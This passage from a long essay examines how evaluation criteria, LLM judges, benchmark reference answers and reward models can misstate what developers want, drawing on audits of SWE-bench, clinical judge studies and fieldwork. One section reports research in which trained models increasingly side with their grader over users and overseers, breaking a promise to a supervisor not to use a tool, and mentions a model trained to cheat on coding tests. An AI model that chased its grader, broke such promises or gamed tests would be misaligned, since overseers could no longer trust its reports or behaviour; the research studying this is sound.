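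The reason for a revision is also informative. The dietitian objected to certain diets out of concern for patients' health, and that objection would apply to any model's answers. The InstructAI team, by contrast, replaced expert raters because rating was tedious. That was a good reason to look for a less tedious method, but it was not evidence that the developers' ratings meant the same thing as the experts'.

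The direction of revisions is a weaker sign. As a team learns, it will sometimes make its criteria stricter, so if every revision raises the score, somebody should ask why. Rescoring the old outputs under the new criteria would at least keep the team from mistaking a change in criteria for a better product.

Criteria may also need to change when customers start using a product for new tasks. Chou and colleagues describe a coding assistant that a company tests on routine debugging but that customers later use to move code between systems. More data from the debugging test could not show how well the assistant handles the new task. The company could legitimately add a criterion for that task even if nobody had thought of it at the start.

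### The case for LLM judges

Once a team has criteria, an LLM judge can apply them far more often than people could. Two LLM judges both assessed 20,548 answers in *SciIntBench* (2026), a test of whether models respect the norms of research integrity. A person spending about two minutes on each answer would have needed nearly 700 hours. The judges reached the same decision on 96.3% of the answers. Three people labelled a sample of 1,000 answers, and each pair of them agreed slightly less often, between 90.5% and 93.2% of the time.

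Judges can also match human verdicts closely when the criteria are clear. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), a test of obscure knowledge, a judge based on GPT-5.6-Sol gave the same label as human annotators for 90% to 93% of answers and ranked four models in the same order. It scored all four slightly too high. The largest excess, two percentage points, was for GPT-5.6-Sol's own answers and was too small to change the ranking.

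On harder questions, experts disagree with each other too. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) had five experts compare each of ten pairs of research reports. A GPT-5.5 judge matched 68% of the individual verdicts and the majority verdict on eight of the ten pairs. It agreed with a typical expert more often than two experts agreed with each other, but any judge that tracks the majority would do the same. If five experts split four to one, the majority verdict matches 80% of them, while only six of the ten possible pairings of experts agree. Tracking the majority is still useful in a judge, but ten pairs of reports are too few to establish that this one does.

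### Where judges and experts disagree

In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked 149 American physicians to compare four AI systems' answers to questions that doctors had asked at work. They then had three of the systems judge the same pairs of answers. The systems generally agreed with the physicians about which one was best, but not about the order of the other three.

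| Judge | Average rank correlation with physicians | Equivalent share of system pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.467 | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.267 | 63% |
| The three models together | −0.067 | 47% |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.200 | 40% |

GPT-5.5 ordered fewer than half the pairs correctly, which is worse than chance, partly because it strongly favoured its own answers, which the physicians had ranked last. Combining the models did not solve the problem. However, with only four systems to rank, a single swap changes these figures considerably.

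The physicians' ratings are also an imperfect standard. Two physicians who compared the same answers agreed about three-quarters of the time, and much of that agreement could have been due to chance. GPT-5.5's answers were shorter in 83% of its comparisons, and every system scored better for accuracy when its answer was longer. Longer answers may have been more accurate, or the physicians may have favoured length itself, as other raters do. OpenEvidence, whose specialised tool ranked first, also supplied most of the questions and sent out the surveys. This matters more for the tool's ranking than for the comparison between physicians and judges.

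Adding more LLM judges does not necessarily help if they all make the same mistake. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), four LLM judges rated a sample of only 50 answers, and all were more lenient than the stricter clinician about whether the answers showed appropriate uncertainty. But a study cited in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) found that several small judges from different model families could track human raters better than one large judge. A panel helps when its members make different mistakes, and a team must compare the panel with human raters to find out whether they do.

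High agreement can also hide a misreading of the rubric. *EduFair-Bench* (2026), which evaluates AI tutors, reports good overall agreement between people and its judge. But in one conversation, a tutor asked the student a question and then answered it, and the judge gave the tutor credit for guiding the student. The rubric explicitly ruled out credit in this case. For a product like InstructAI, the same mistake would reward a chatbot for doing the student's thinking.

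Some judges may barely use the criterion they are given. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) kept medical answers the same but reversed the criterion for judging them. The verdict reversed for only 16.8% of the answers by one model and 32.2% of those by another. These low rates probably overstate the problem, because an answer that never mentions seeing a doctor fails both "recommends seeing a doctor" and "advises against seeing a doctor", so the same verdict can be correct both times. A small language model also wrote the reversed criteria, which the researchers checked only qualitatively. Even so, any team could easily test its own judge by reversing a few criteria.

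### Correcting a judge with expert ratings

A team doesn't have to choose between a judge and experts. One method that Chou and colleagues describe, prediction-powered inference, uses a small expert sample to correct the judge's scores:

corrected pass rate = judge's rate on all answers + (experts' rate on the sample − judge's rate on the sample).

Suppose a judge passes 88% of 10,000 answers. Experts rate a random 200 of them and pass 81%, while the judge passes 90% of the same 200. The corrected rate is 88 + (81 − 90), or 79%.

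The experts' 200 ratings alone give a margin of error of 5.4 percentage points. Adding a judge that disagrees with the experts on 13% of the sample lowers the margin only to about 4.9 points, while a judge that disagrees on only 3% lowers it to about 2.5. A judge therefore saves a lot of expert time only where it agrees closely with experts, and the team needs some expert ratings to find out where that is.

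Teams have to repeat the correction when the judge changes. *Who Drifted* (2026) examines how to tell whether a change in scores comes from the product or from the judge, for example after an update to the judge's model or a stricter scoring prompt. A team can keep a fixed set of old answers and rescore them after every update. Because the answers are the same, lower scores mean the judge has become stricter.

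## Making the reference answers that models are tested against

Product teams keep most of their criteria private. To compare models from different developers, researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Most benchmarks need reference answers, which people often produce in the same way as training labels. In many projects, both come from one labelled collection, which the makers split at random into a part for training and a part for testing. Such a test can show that a model has only memorised its training cases, but it can't reveal a mistake repeated throughout the collection.

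Suppose annotators label 1,000 breast scans as suspicious or harmless, looking only at each patient's latest image. In 50 of the scans, a lump looks suspicious but has not changed for five years, so a doctor who compared it with earlier images would call it harmless. The annotators mark all 50 as suspicious and label the other 950 correctly. A model trained on similar labels makes the same 50 mistakes and 20 others, so it agrees with the annotators on 980 scans and scores 98%. A doctor who checks the earlier images gets every scan right but scores only 95%, lower than the model, which is right about 93% of the scans.

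### Five diagnostic tools at an American hospital

In *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021) studied how managers at a large American hospital decided whether to adopt AI tools for reading medical images. Between January and November 2019, the researchers observed 31 evaluation meetings in the radiology department and conducted 22 interviews. Most of the 23 managers still read scans themselves, so they could compare the tools with their own daily work.

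The managers chose five tools with high reported accuracy, then tested them in pilot studies at the hospital. A score of 1 means perfect agreement with the reference answers.

| Tool | Reported score | Developers' reference answers | Hospital's reference answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tumour outlines | 0.79 to 0.91 | Outlines by one of four experts, revised by a neuroradiologist | One senior neuroradiologist's outlines |
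| Bone age from hand X-rays | 0.989 | Average of three radiologists' estimates | Average of two radiologists' estimates |
| Chest X-ray triage | 0.85 to 0.97 | Four radiologists' diagnoses | Two radiologists' consensus |
| Mammograms | 0.93 | Biopsy results | Mostly one radiologist's diagnoses |
| Breast ultrasound | 0.88 | Biopsy results or diagnoses at one-year follow-up | Mostly one radiologist's diagnoses |

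All five tools disappointed the managers, one of whom called the brain tool's outlines "atrocious" because they included half the scalp. To find out why, the managers compared how the developers had made the labels with how radiologists work. Radiologists routinely look at a patient's earlier images, and the profession regards failing to do so as malpractice. But the readers in the mammogram study had seen only the current image, because the developers wanted a controlled comparison with the tool. The ultrasound tool used two cropped images and left out clinical information that the managers considered very important. Lebovitz and colleagues call the recorded diagnosis "know-what" and the practices that experts use to reach it "know-how".

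The managers then began to doubt their reference answers. Radiologists use several standards for outlining brain tumours and estimating bone age, and these give different results. When the managers projected one of the hospital's tumour outlines on a screen, one manager said it was acceptable under the usual protocol, but that the protocol might not be a good standard.

The study does not establish that poor labels caused the poor results. The brain tool's developers, for example, had used clean, research-grade images, while the hospital's were messier. Lebovitz and colleagues also describe the managers' reactions to the pilots instead of reporting accuracy figures. The two breast tools fit their argument least well. The paper says that all five reported scores were based on experts' labels, but its summary lists biopsies or follow-up for these two. The hospital's pilots used a weaker standard,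 so a tool could have been marked wrong for disagreeing with a mistaken radiologist. And if biopsies supplied the answers for the mammogram tool, hiding the earlier images would have made the radiologists, whom the tool reportedly beat by 0.11, do worse than usual without affecting those answers.

Three of the tools still moved towards use. A manager in the brain section thought the existing way of measuring tumours was so bad that almost anything would be an improvement. The chest tool would only move urgent cases up the queue, and doctors would still make every diagnosis. The managers had therefore relabelled an enlarged heart from "abnormal" to "normal" in the reference answers. This would have been an error in a test of diagnosis, but it made sense in a test of which cases were urgent.

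### Defining a problem by building its test

In computer vision, saliency means whatever first attracts attention in a picture. People notice different things first, so for years nobody had a good way to test a saliency program on ordinary photographs. Jaton (2017), in *We get the algorithms of our ground truths*, recounts how Liu and other researchers got around this in 2007 by asking only which single object stands out most.

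The researchers started with 130,099 photographs and kept the 20,840 that seemed to them to contain only one such object. Three people drew a rectangle around the object in each photograph, and the researchers kept the roughly 13,000 images on which the rectangles shared at least 80% of their pixels. Nine other people then labelled 5,000 of these. The resulting reference answers were very consistent, but the researchers had discarded 84% of the photographs before anyone drew a rectangle, and more than a third of the rest because people disagreed. Because of this filtering, a program could do well on the test and still be no help with ordinary pictures such as family photographs.

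The rectangles also distorted the scores. A ball fills only about 79% of the square around it, so a program that outlined the ball exactly would score about 79% for recall, the share of the target that a program finds, while a program that returned the whole square would score 100%. In 2008, Wang and Li pointed out this problem and traced exact outlines for 300 of the images. Some later tests included two objects, but researchers still treated saliency as a matter of separating objects from their background, and competed on speed and accuracy.

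Jaton spent two years in a European laboratory and watched three researchers try to change the question again. They believed that faces attract attention, that most people's photographs contain several things worth looking at, and that some of these matter more than others. No existing test had reference answers that reflected these beliefs, so between November 2013 and March 2014 they made their own test. They collected 800 photographs, 632 of them with faces, and paid 30 crowdworkers to draw rectangles around whatever stood out. They overlaid the rectangles to find the regions that most people had chosen, then spent a week tracing the outlines by hand.

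Some of the researchers' decisions would not be visible in the finished dataset. One researcher suggested leaving out some basketball photographs because people might recognise the players. A colleague agreed that a famous face probably attracts more attention, and said the team did not want to model this. A program built on the dataset would therefore learn what stands out in photographs of strangers, although fame may affect where people look in real photographs.

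The team designed its algorithm using 250 of the images and tested it on the rest, where it beat the existing algorithms. A major conference rejected the paper in June 2014, partly because the team had tested the algorithm only on its own images. One researcher told Jaton that the older tests contained hardly any faces. Jaton adds that the new algorithm would have lost to the older ones on those tests.

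The reviewers were right to be wary, since it is easy to do well on a test you wrote yourself. But the older tests could only measure how well the new algorithm did the old task. Jaton concludes that scores can rank algorithms only if they were built for the same or very similar reference answers. That goes a little too far if both algorithms are meant for the same use. Someone who wanted to crop photographs automatically could try both and ask people which results they preferred. A year later, the team presented the same work at a smaller conference as a new set of reference answers, with the algorithm as an example of its use, and won the prize for best short paper.

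Similar work goes on outside computer vision. *Groundwork for AI* (Jaton, 2023) examines a cancer research consortium that had to establish which tumour markers counted as correct targets before anyone could test an algorithm for predicting them.

Large benchmarks also require many people to cooperate. The one that Engdahl studied needed four standards, covering which daily activities to represent and how to turn them into data, annotate them and use them as a benchmark. Because written standards were not enough, the makers also had to do what Engdahl calls alignment work, the less visible effort of keeping everyone cooperating.

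When laboratories agree on how to collect data, the dataset becomes more uniform, which is not always an advantage. Suppose several laboratories film people cooking and agree to ask them to keep their hands in view of the camera. The annotators can then label every action consistently, and models will score well. But people at home often turn away or reach behind things, and the benchmark would not measure how well the models perform when they do.

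### Faults in the coding tests

Coding looks like an easier case, because a computer can run a program and check the result. SWE-bench, released in 2023, uses problems that developers have already solved in 12 open-source projects. A model receives a description of the problem and the old code, and has to change the code to solve it. It passes if the changed code satisfies hidden tests that came with the developers' solution. In 2024, OpenAI and a group of software engineers reviewed 1,699 of the problems, with three people on each, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

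OpenAI later stopped using this benchmark and explained why in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026). At least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5%, the tests required details that the description left open. For example, one set of tests called a function by a name that the description never mentioned, so a working solution that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description did not include. One description covered a single bug, but its tests covered three, because the original developer had fixed all three at once.

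The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4% of the full 500. A model that failed all of them could score at most 83.6%, which would leave little room to show progress beyond the 80.9% that the best models had already reached. Models did pass some of them, though. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible, apparently with help from memory. In one case, the tests required a parameter that the description did not explicitly call for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it knew when the project had introduced that parameter.

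Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could reproduce details of some problems or their solutions, so they must have seen this material in training. Gemini 3 Flash did this for one problem when given only its identification number. When a faulty test requires a name used in the original solution, a model that remembers the solution passes, while one that has never seen it fails for choosing a different name. On such problems, a higher score is evidence of exposure to the answers, though OpenAI did not calculate how much of the overall score came from memory.

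OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, in its place. The best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then also audited SWE-Bench Pro and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

Both benchmarks reused tests that developers had written to confirm that one particular change worked. Those developers had no reason to allow for every other correct solution. The benchmark makers started with what was available, as did the data scientists who chose targets from whatever their organisations had recorded.

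### Asking whether a maintainer would accept the code

Tests of whether code works leave out much of what makes it useful. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the non-profit evaluator METR recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter an open-source project. They reviewed 296 changes written by AI models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, without being told who or what had written each one. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in their decisions.

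Some of the rejected changes did not solve the problem or broke other code, which better tests could catch. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, and they would have passed even flawless functional tests. METR does not treat the result as a limit on what the models could do, because the models had one attempt each, whereas human developers usually receive comments and revise their work.

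The coding company Cognition built a benchmark around whether a project's maintainers would accept a code change. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version, which has 150 tasks. Maintainers of open-source projects spent more than 40 hours on each task and turned their standards into a rubric. Some criteria are "blockers", which a change must meet before the maintainer would accept it. A change that fails any blocker scores zero, while one that meets them all earns a weighted score for all the criteria it meets.

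The designers tried to avoid the faults of earlier tests. If a solution uses an unexpected function name, a language model can adapt the tests to it. Before a task is used, its author tries to pass with a deliberately incomplete solution, then writes a correct but unusual one to see whether the rubric rejects it.

In one task, Claude Opus 4.8 had to send all of a program's warnings through a new function. It sent the first line of a long warning through the function but printed the other lines directly. The output was the same, so the code would have passed a test of the output. It failed the rubric because a later change to the function would not affect the other lines. A score of zero is reasonable if the code will go straight into use. But a maintainer who could ask for a correction would lose only a few minutes and might still consider the model very helpful.

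Cognition has since revised the benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the revised version scores a run as zero if the model unfairly consulted sources containing the solution. The benchmark still tests whether models can write fixes that a project could merge.

Lu and colleagues report an 81% improvement on SWE-Bench Pro, but they describe it in one place as a reduction in wrong solutions that pass and in another as a reduction in both kinds of grading error. Cognition had no plans to publish the tasks in the first version, which makes leaks less likely but prevents other maintainers from checking whether they would insist on the same blockers.

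### Reference answers when experts disagree

Maintainers might well disagree about blockers. METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and its maintainers would have accepted only 68% of them. On average, they considered these changes about 90% of the way to being acceptable, so they seem to have recognised good work but applied a different threshold for acceptance from their colleagues. METR's maintainers also lacked the projects' usual automatic checks, which may have made them more cautious.

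METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted received an adjusted score of 50%. The adjustment makes the average fairer, but it can't show which individual verdicts were too harsh. A fixed rubric like FrontierCode's makes grading more repeatable, though one project's maintainers still chose the standard for acceptance.

The difficulty is greater for research proposals, which nobody can run to see whether they work. Suppose a benchmark asks models to choose the better of two proposals and uses one group of experts' choices as the reference answers. Suppose also that a second group of equally good experts matches those answers on 75% of the pairs.

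That 75% limits what a high score could mean. Say one proposal in each pair really is better, and the experts in both groups are right with probability a. If their mistakes are independent, they agree with probability

a² + (1 − a)².

This equals 0.75 when a is about 0.85. A perfect judge would then match the labels on only 85% of pairs and lose marks on the other 15%, where the labels are wrong. A model could score higher by learning the experts' mistakes along with their good judgement. If the experts tend to make the same mistakes, the labels are less accurate than this calculation suggests. Some pairs may have no better proposal, for example when one is more original and the other more likely to succeed.

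### What audits find and what they miss

Benchmark makers can reply that they find such faults themselves. OpenAI helped to create SWE-bench Verified and then published its defects. It also withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro, even though this meant admitting a second mistake. AI is also making audits cheaper. In the Pro audit, an automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then ran tests and inspected the code, and a researcher made the final decisions. Five software engineers also reviewed each task. The review with AI agents found 200 broken tasks, and the engineers found 249.

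Audits are good at finding wrong answers and leaked items because auditors can compare them with something definite, such as the task description or the published solution. But how auditors choose items affects what they find. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified started with problems that a model had often failed, so it was likely to find tests that rejected correct solutions and much less likely to find tests that accepted incomplete ones. The Pro audit did look for overly lenient tests. The engineers identified them as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the review with AI agents did so in 4.1%.

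A test that measures the wrong thing is harder to catch when it is well made. An auditor who checked the 2007 saliency dataset would have found clear photographs and rectangles on which nine people largely agreed. No single item was wrong, but the dataset lacked cluttered photographs. An auditor could notice this only by considering what people would use the programs for.

*A Framework for Generating Valid Context-Specific Benchmarks through Expert Guidance* (Truong, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) proposes criteria for judging a test as a whole. Coverage measures how many of the relevant kinds of case appear often enough in the test, and realism measures how closely the items resemble what users write. The researchers tried their approach with social workers in American schools who use chatbots to prepare questions for teachers. Six of the social workers reviewed computer-generated test items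 and consistently found those based on detailed expert guidance more realistic than those from a standard method.

Coverage is measured against somebody's list of relevant cases. If a list for saliency includes only single objects of different sizes and colours, a dataset can cover the whole list without containing any family groups. Checking for realism is a better safeguard against such omissions, but it requires examples from real users to compare with the dataset. The team that built a chatbot for university teachers had no recordings of real consultations, so it could not have made this comparison.

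An audit can detect that a test measures the wrong thing if it starts from how people will use the model. METR asked maintainers about code that had already passed, and the hospital's managers tried the diagnostic tools in their own department. Such checks need people who know the work, and their time is expensive. The maintainers in METR's study covered 95 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, from three of its 12 projects.

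## What field studies and benchmark experiments each can show

Most field studies end before anyone measures a model, so they cannot show how much a changed goal affects what a system does. In the usual experiment on misspecification, researchers pick an objective to treat as the true one, train a model on an imperfect version of it, and measure how well the model does on both.

Nobody can say exactly how far a real company's ratings fall short of helpfulness. Declaring one score to be true is artificial, but it lets researchers check as many answers as they like against that score.

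### Reward-model overoptimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used this design to find out how far developers can optimise a language model against a reward model before the language model's answers get worse. Paying people to judge enough answers would have cost too much, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to pick the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. They trained smaller reward models on these choices, optimised a language model against each one, and scored its answers with the gold model.

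One of their two methods of optimisation was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the small reward model picks its favourite. As n grew, the small model's score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell. The gain in gold score followed the formula

R(d) = d(α − βd).

Here d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the language model's usual ones. It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The constant α sets the early gain, and β sets how quickly the small model's errors reduce it. For example, if α is 0.8 and β is 0.2, the gain peaks at 0.8 when d is 2, which takes about 150 answers per question. With 22,000 answers, d is 3 and the gain has fallen to 0.6. The researchers chose the formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it also predicted the results for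 up to 60,000.

Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall. Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced overoptimisation. A larger language model gained less from the optimisation but did not overoptimise more. Penalising the language model for moving away from its starting point, a common safeguard, had much the same effect as stopping early, though this may depend on the settings.

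These were GPT-3 models, and later researchers have extended the work. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the same rise and fall appears in methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. It adds that earlier studies often take the proxy as given and don't examine how much optimisation the preference data behind it can support.

The gold model's labels contain none of the errors that human annotators make when they are tired, short of time or misread a guideline. The experiment therefore measures the gap between a set of labels and a reward model fitted to them, but not any gap between the labels and what people wanted. Gao and colleagues call this their main limitation. If the gold model, like the annotators, gave higher scores to the long answer that wrongly rules out an interaction between ibuprofen and blood-pressure tablets, its scores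 would rise as the chatbot gave such answers more often. The experiment would record this as an improvement.

### Models that follow their grader

A more recent experiment examines what a model learns about the scoring process. In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores the model's outputs. A model may learn to do what its developers want, or to work out what the grader rewards and do that. Both kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. If the grader mistakenly rewards something else, the second kind will do that instead, even if it knows what the developers intended.

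In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, gave two copies of a model opposite beliefs by fine-tuning each on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents. One copy learned that OpenAI's grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders want honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The documents described what the grader rewards and what the leaders want but never how models behave, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. They set the grader against the leaders because, in early trials with only one party, models inferred that the others favoured the same thing.

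Both copies then did a coding task in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool they needed to finish the job. The researchers repeated this with an early and a late checkpoint (saved versions of the model) from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
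|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The researchers also gave the models beliefs about trivial matters of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. They compared these results in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), because a rate already near 0% or 100% has little room to move. On that scale, the gaps in the table would be about 0.7 and 4.2. Over four checkpoints and 14 coding tests, the models increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leaders and a fictional EU law. The gaps changed much less when the conflict did not involve the grader, so the shift was not just a general increase in the documents' influence on later checkpoints.

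To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leaders. The method usually identified whom each model had been trained to please, but on three of four tests the user-pleasing model seemed to lean slightly towards the grader. They also tried the method on a model that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained in a way that led it to cheat on coding tests. That model shifted towards the grader's preferred style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training. For a second model, the shift rose only from 2 points to 15.

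The comparison between copies is good evidence that beliefs about the grader changed what the late checkpoint did. The evidence that reinforcement learning generally has this effect is weaker, because the trend comes from one training run and mostly from short tasks. The researchers had to revise their documents and training many times before the method worked reliably. If the method found no effect in a new model, they could not easily tell whether the model's beliefs about its grader did not affect what it did or the method had failed.

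The experimenters invented the conflict between grader and leaders. Their results show how a model like this would respond to a badly specified grader, but not which of o3's real graders contained mistakes, who wrote them or what else they had considered. Højmark and colleagues suggest that a sudden rise in the gap during training might be a sign that a grader is rewarding something unintended. Developers would then need to know which tasks and graders they had recently added, and why.

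### What an observer adds

A company might try to recover those reasons afterwards. Wu describes how the drug company AstraZeneca hired an outside auditor to check its AI projects against its published principles. The auditor turned each principle into statements, such as one about using robust and inclusive datasets, then checked them through interviews and company documents. Wu objects that such audits miss the alternatives people considered and the factors that shaped their choice. An auditor could have confirmed that CarCorp's credit records were inclusive without learning that the staff had first wanted to match each borrower with a dealer.

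Observers have recorded decisions that could not be seen in the end result, such as the choice to leave famous basketball players out of a test of what attracts attention. They have also recorded workarounds. Annotators in India, for example, skipped ambiguous products to protect their accuracy scores. In Sofia, fieldworkers noticed that nobody had asked how to tell a 64-year-old from a 66-year-old in a photograph. An interviewer would have struggled to learn this by asking about problems with the project, because the manager did not think there were any.

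Field findings also help experimenters, who can only vary what they have thought of. A researcher who has never watched annotators work might compare long and short guidelines but not think to test the effect of a skip button. Seeing annotators skip items does not establish that skipping harms a model, but it gives the researcher a reason to test whether it does.

### The limits of fieldwork

Fieldworkers usually visit one or two sites, which is too few to show how common a practice is. If only 22% of firms had a practice, there would still be about a 5% chance that two firms chosen at random both had it. Field studies may also miss the worst practices, because a firm with something to hide is less likely to admit fieldworkers, although other firms refuse only to protect their clients' secrets.

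The confidentiality agreements that give researchers access to a labelling office can also prevent them from naming its clients. When a client isn't named, nobody else can look up its product and test whether the labels affected it.

Observers have commitments of their own, which may affect what they look for and whom they believe, though this doesn't make what they saw untrue. The organisers of the Data Workers' Inquiry wanted to support labour organising, while Wu and Szymanski helped to build the systems they studied. *Observers Observed* (2023), an essay on ethnographers in Silicon Valley, warns that companies can use in-house researchers to rubber-stamp products. It adds that ethnographers who think of themselves as perpetual outsiders have made new markets visible to corporations.

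Some anthropologists worry that the growing demand for ethnographies of AI will produce careless ones. In *Key points for an ethnography of AI* (2024), van Voorst and Ahlin argue that results can be distorted unless researchers commit to the fieldwork, build trust with the people they study and pay attention to what is subtle, ambiguous or noticeably missing. They accept that good fieldwork can be short. But a visitor who spends two days photographing the hourly tracker in a labelling office will probably not hear about the skipped items, because annotators have no reason to tell a stranger.

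Fieldwork can explain how a labelling rule arose, but even excellent fieldwork can't measure how much the rule affects a model. If annotators count some SUVs as cars, the error might ruin a model that estimates fuel sales by vehicle type but make no difference to one that counts vehicles. Researchers have to train or test a model to find out whether the rule matters.

### Where the evidence meets

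Some experiments begin with annotators and end with a model. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 917 American crowdworkers to five layouts of the same task. All the workers used the same definitions to label tweets as hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. One layout put everything on a single screen. Others asked about the two categories on separate screens, or had workers answer one question for up to 50 tweets before starting the other.

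Depending on the layout, workers labelled between 26.8% and 33.5% of tweets as hate speech and between 51.6% and 59.0% as offensive. Both figures were lowest for the single screen. The researchers then trained an older language model, BERT, on the labels from each layout, repeating the training ten times. When tested on labels from all five layouts, the models trained on single-screen labels were the least accurate at recognising offensive language, at 77.2% compared with 79.2% to 80.2% for the others. For hate speech, the ranking of the layouts depended on the measure of accuracy.

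This is good evidence that a detail nobody would consider part of the goal can change a model. It does not show which layout came closest to the goal, because Kern and colleagues had no independent answer about which tweets were hateful. They suspect that the single screen is the most common layout in practice, since it needs the fewest clicks. They also suggest that fatigue may explain some weak results from the second batch of 50 tweets, which someone watching the workers could have checked.

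*AIR* (2025) varies the guidelines, from none to detailed questions written for each prompt, but its annotator is a language model, and people may misunderstand guidelines in other ways. The table lists the most relevant evidence at each point where misspecification can enter, and what would connect the field studies to the benchmark experiments.

| Entry point | Field evidence | Experimental evidence | Missing link |
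|---|---|---|---|
| Target variable | Passi and Barocas followed CarCorp's lead-quality project | Obermeyer and colleagues trained healthcare models on three targets | An observer present when a team chooses the target of a model that goes into use |
| Guidelines | Miceli and colleagues watched work at two labelling firms | Kern and colleagues trained models on labels from five task layouts | Reward models trained on labels from different written guidelines |
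| Time limits | Chandhiramowuli and colleagues sat beside annotators at two Indian centres | Hosking and colleagues found that raters miss more errors in assertive answers | A comparison of raters with different time limits |
| Checks on labels | Harvey and colleagues interviewed ten people in research roles | Ghafouri and colleagues simulated the removal of annotators | Reward models trained with and without those annotators |
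| Model building | Passi and Jackson observed a corporate data science team | Gao and colleagues measured overoptimisation | A record of why a team chose the reward it optimised |
| Evaluation criteria | Szymanski and colleagues followed the InstructAI team for 12 weeks | Feng and colleagues compared LLM judges with physicians | Evidence of how users fare when a team changes its criteria |
| Reference answers | Lebovitz and colleagues observed a hospital's assessment of five tools | METR asked maintainers to review code that had passed its tests | The same models ranked again using the reference answers a team rejected |

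None of the field studies in the table traces an observed labelling decision to the behaviour of a deployed model. It is uncertain whether anyone has done so elsewhere.

There also seems to be no published, independent ethnography of a frontier laboratory, meaning one that trains the most capable models. *Pay no attention to those engineers behind the curtain* (2025) comes fairly close. It is by an anthropologist who interned at an AI hardware company in Toronto from 2023 to 2025. In a June 2026 interview with Qureshi, the journalist Jasmine Sun described her reporting on the people who build frontier AI as an "anthropology of disruption". Her reporting covers their beliefs, fears and motives, but it is journalism about an industry, not a sustained study of how one laboratory specifies its rewards.

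### Designs that would join the two

A client could extend the layout experiment to chatbot ratings by randomising both the guidelines and the time limit. Four groups of raters would compare the same 5,000 pairs of medical answers. Two groups would use the client's original guidelines, and two would use a version that says what to do when the more complete answer is less accurate. With each version, one group would have five minutes per comparison and the other would have as long as it needed, or 12.6 minutes on average. At $15 an hour, the labels would cost about $44,000. A much smaller experiment might fail, because Gao and colleagues found that their reward models barely beat chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, though newer models may need less data.

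The client would train several reward models on each group's labels, since two models can differ even when trained on the same data. It would then optimise the same chatbot against each reward model. Pharmacists with no time limit would rate the resulting answers without knowing which group's labels had been used. Their ratings would provide the independent standard that the tweet experiment lacked.

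The experiment could also settle what kind of error hurry causes. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) represents an annotator's commitment by a number θ in the usual formula for preferences:

P(annotator prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−θ(r(A) − r(B))).

A fully committed annotator has a θ of 1, and one who guesses has a θ of 0. If answer A leads by two points, it wins 88% of comparisons when θ is 1 and 62% when θ is 0.25. The better answer is always more likely to win unless the annotator is guessing. So the formula cannot describe hurried raters if they usually choose a confident but wrong answer that unhurried raters reject.

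If the time limit made no difference to the labels, the raters might have needed only five minutes, or both groups might have asked a chatbot for the answer. A researcher could not tell which from the labels alone, so a fieldworker should sit with some raters from each group.

Raters who sit together will share their interpretations, so the client should randomise whole teams rather than individuals. This makes the experiment less precise. With teams of ten and a correlation of 0.1 between teammates' results, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1, or 1.9, and 200 raters provide about as much information as 105 working independently.

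Testing an alternative that a team has rejected would often take less work. An observer would record the options that people discuss, and engineers would later train a small model on each. Obermeyer and colleagues did the second step when they compared medical costs with chronic conditions as prediction targets, but nobody had recorded whether the manufacturer considered conditions. For labels, the team would need to relabel only a sample, for instance by counting SUVs separately in one hour of the petrol-station footage.

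Researchers could also work backwards from a fault. If a chatbot keeps missing drug interactions, they could find comparisons in which raters preferred an answer that missed one, then look up the guidelines, the time each rater took and any questions the raters asked. They would also need to examine similar comparisons that raters judged correctly, or they might blame a short time limit that was just as common among those.

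### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

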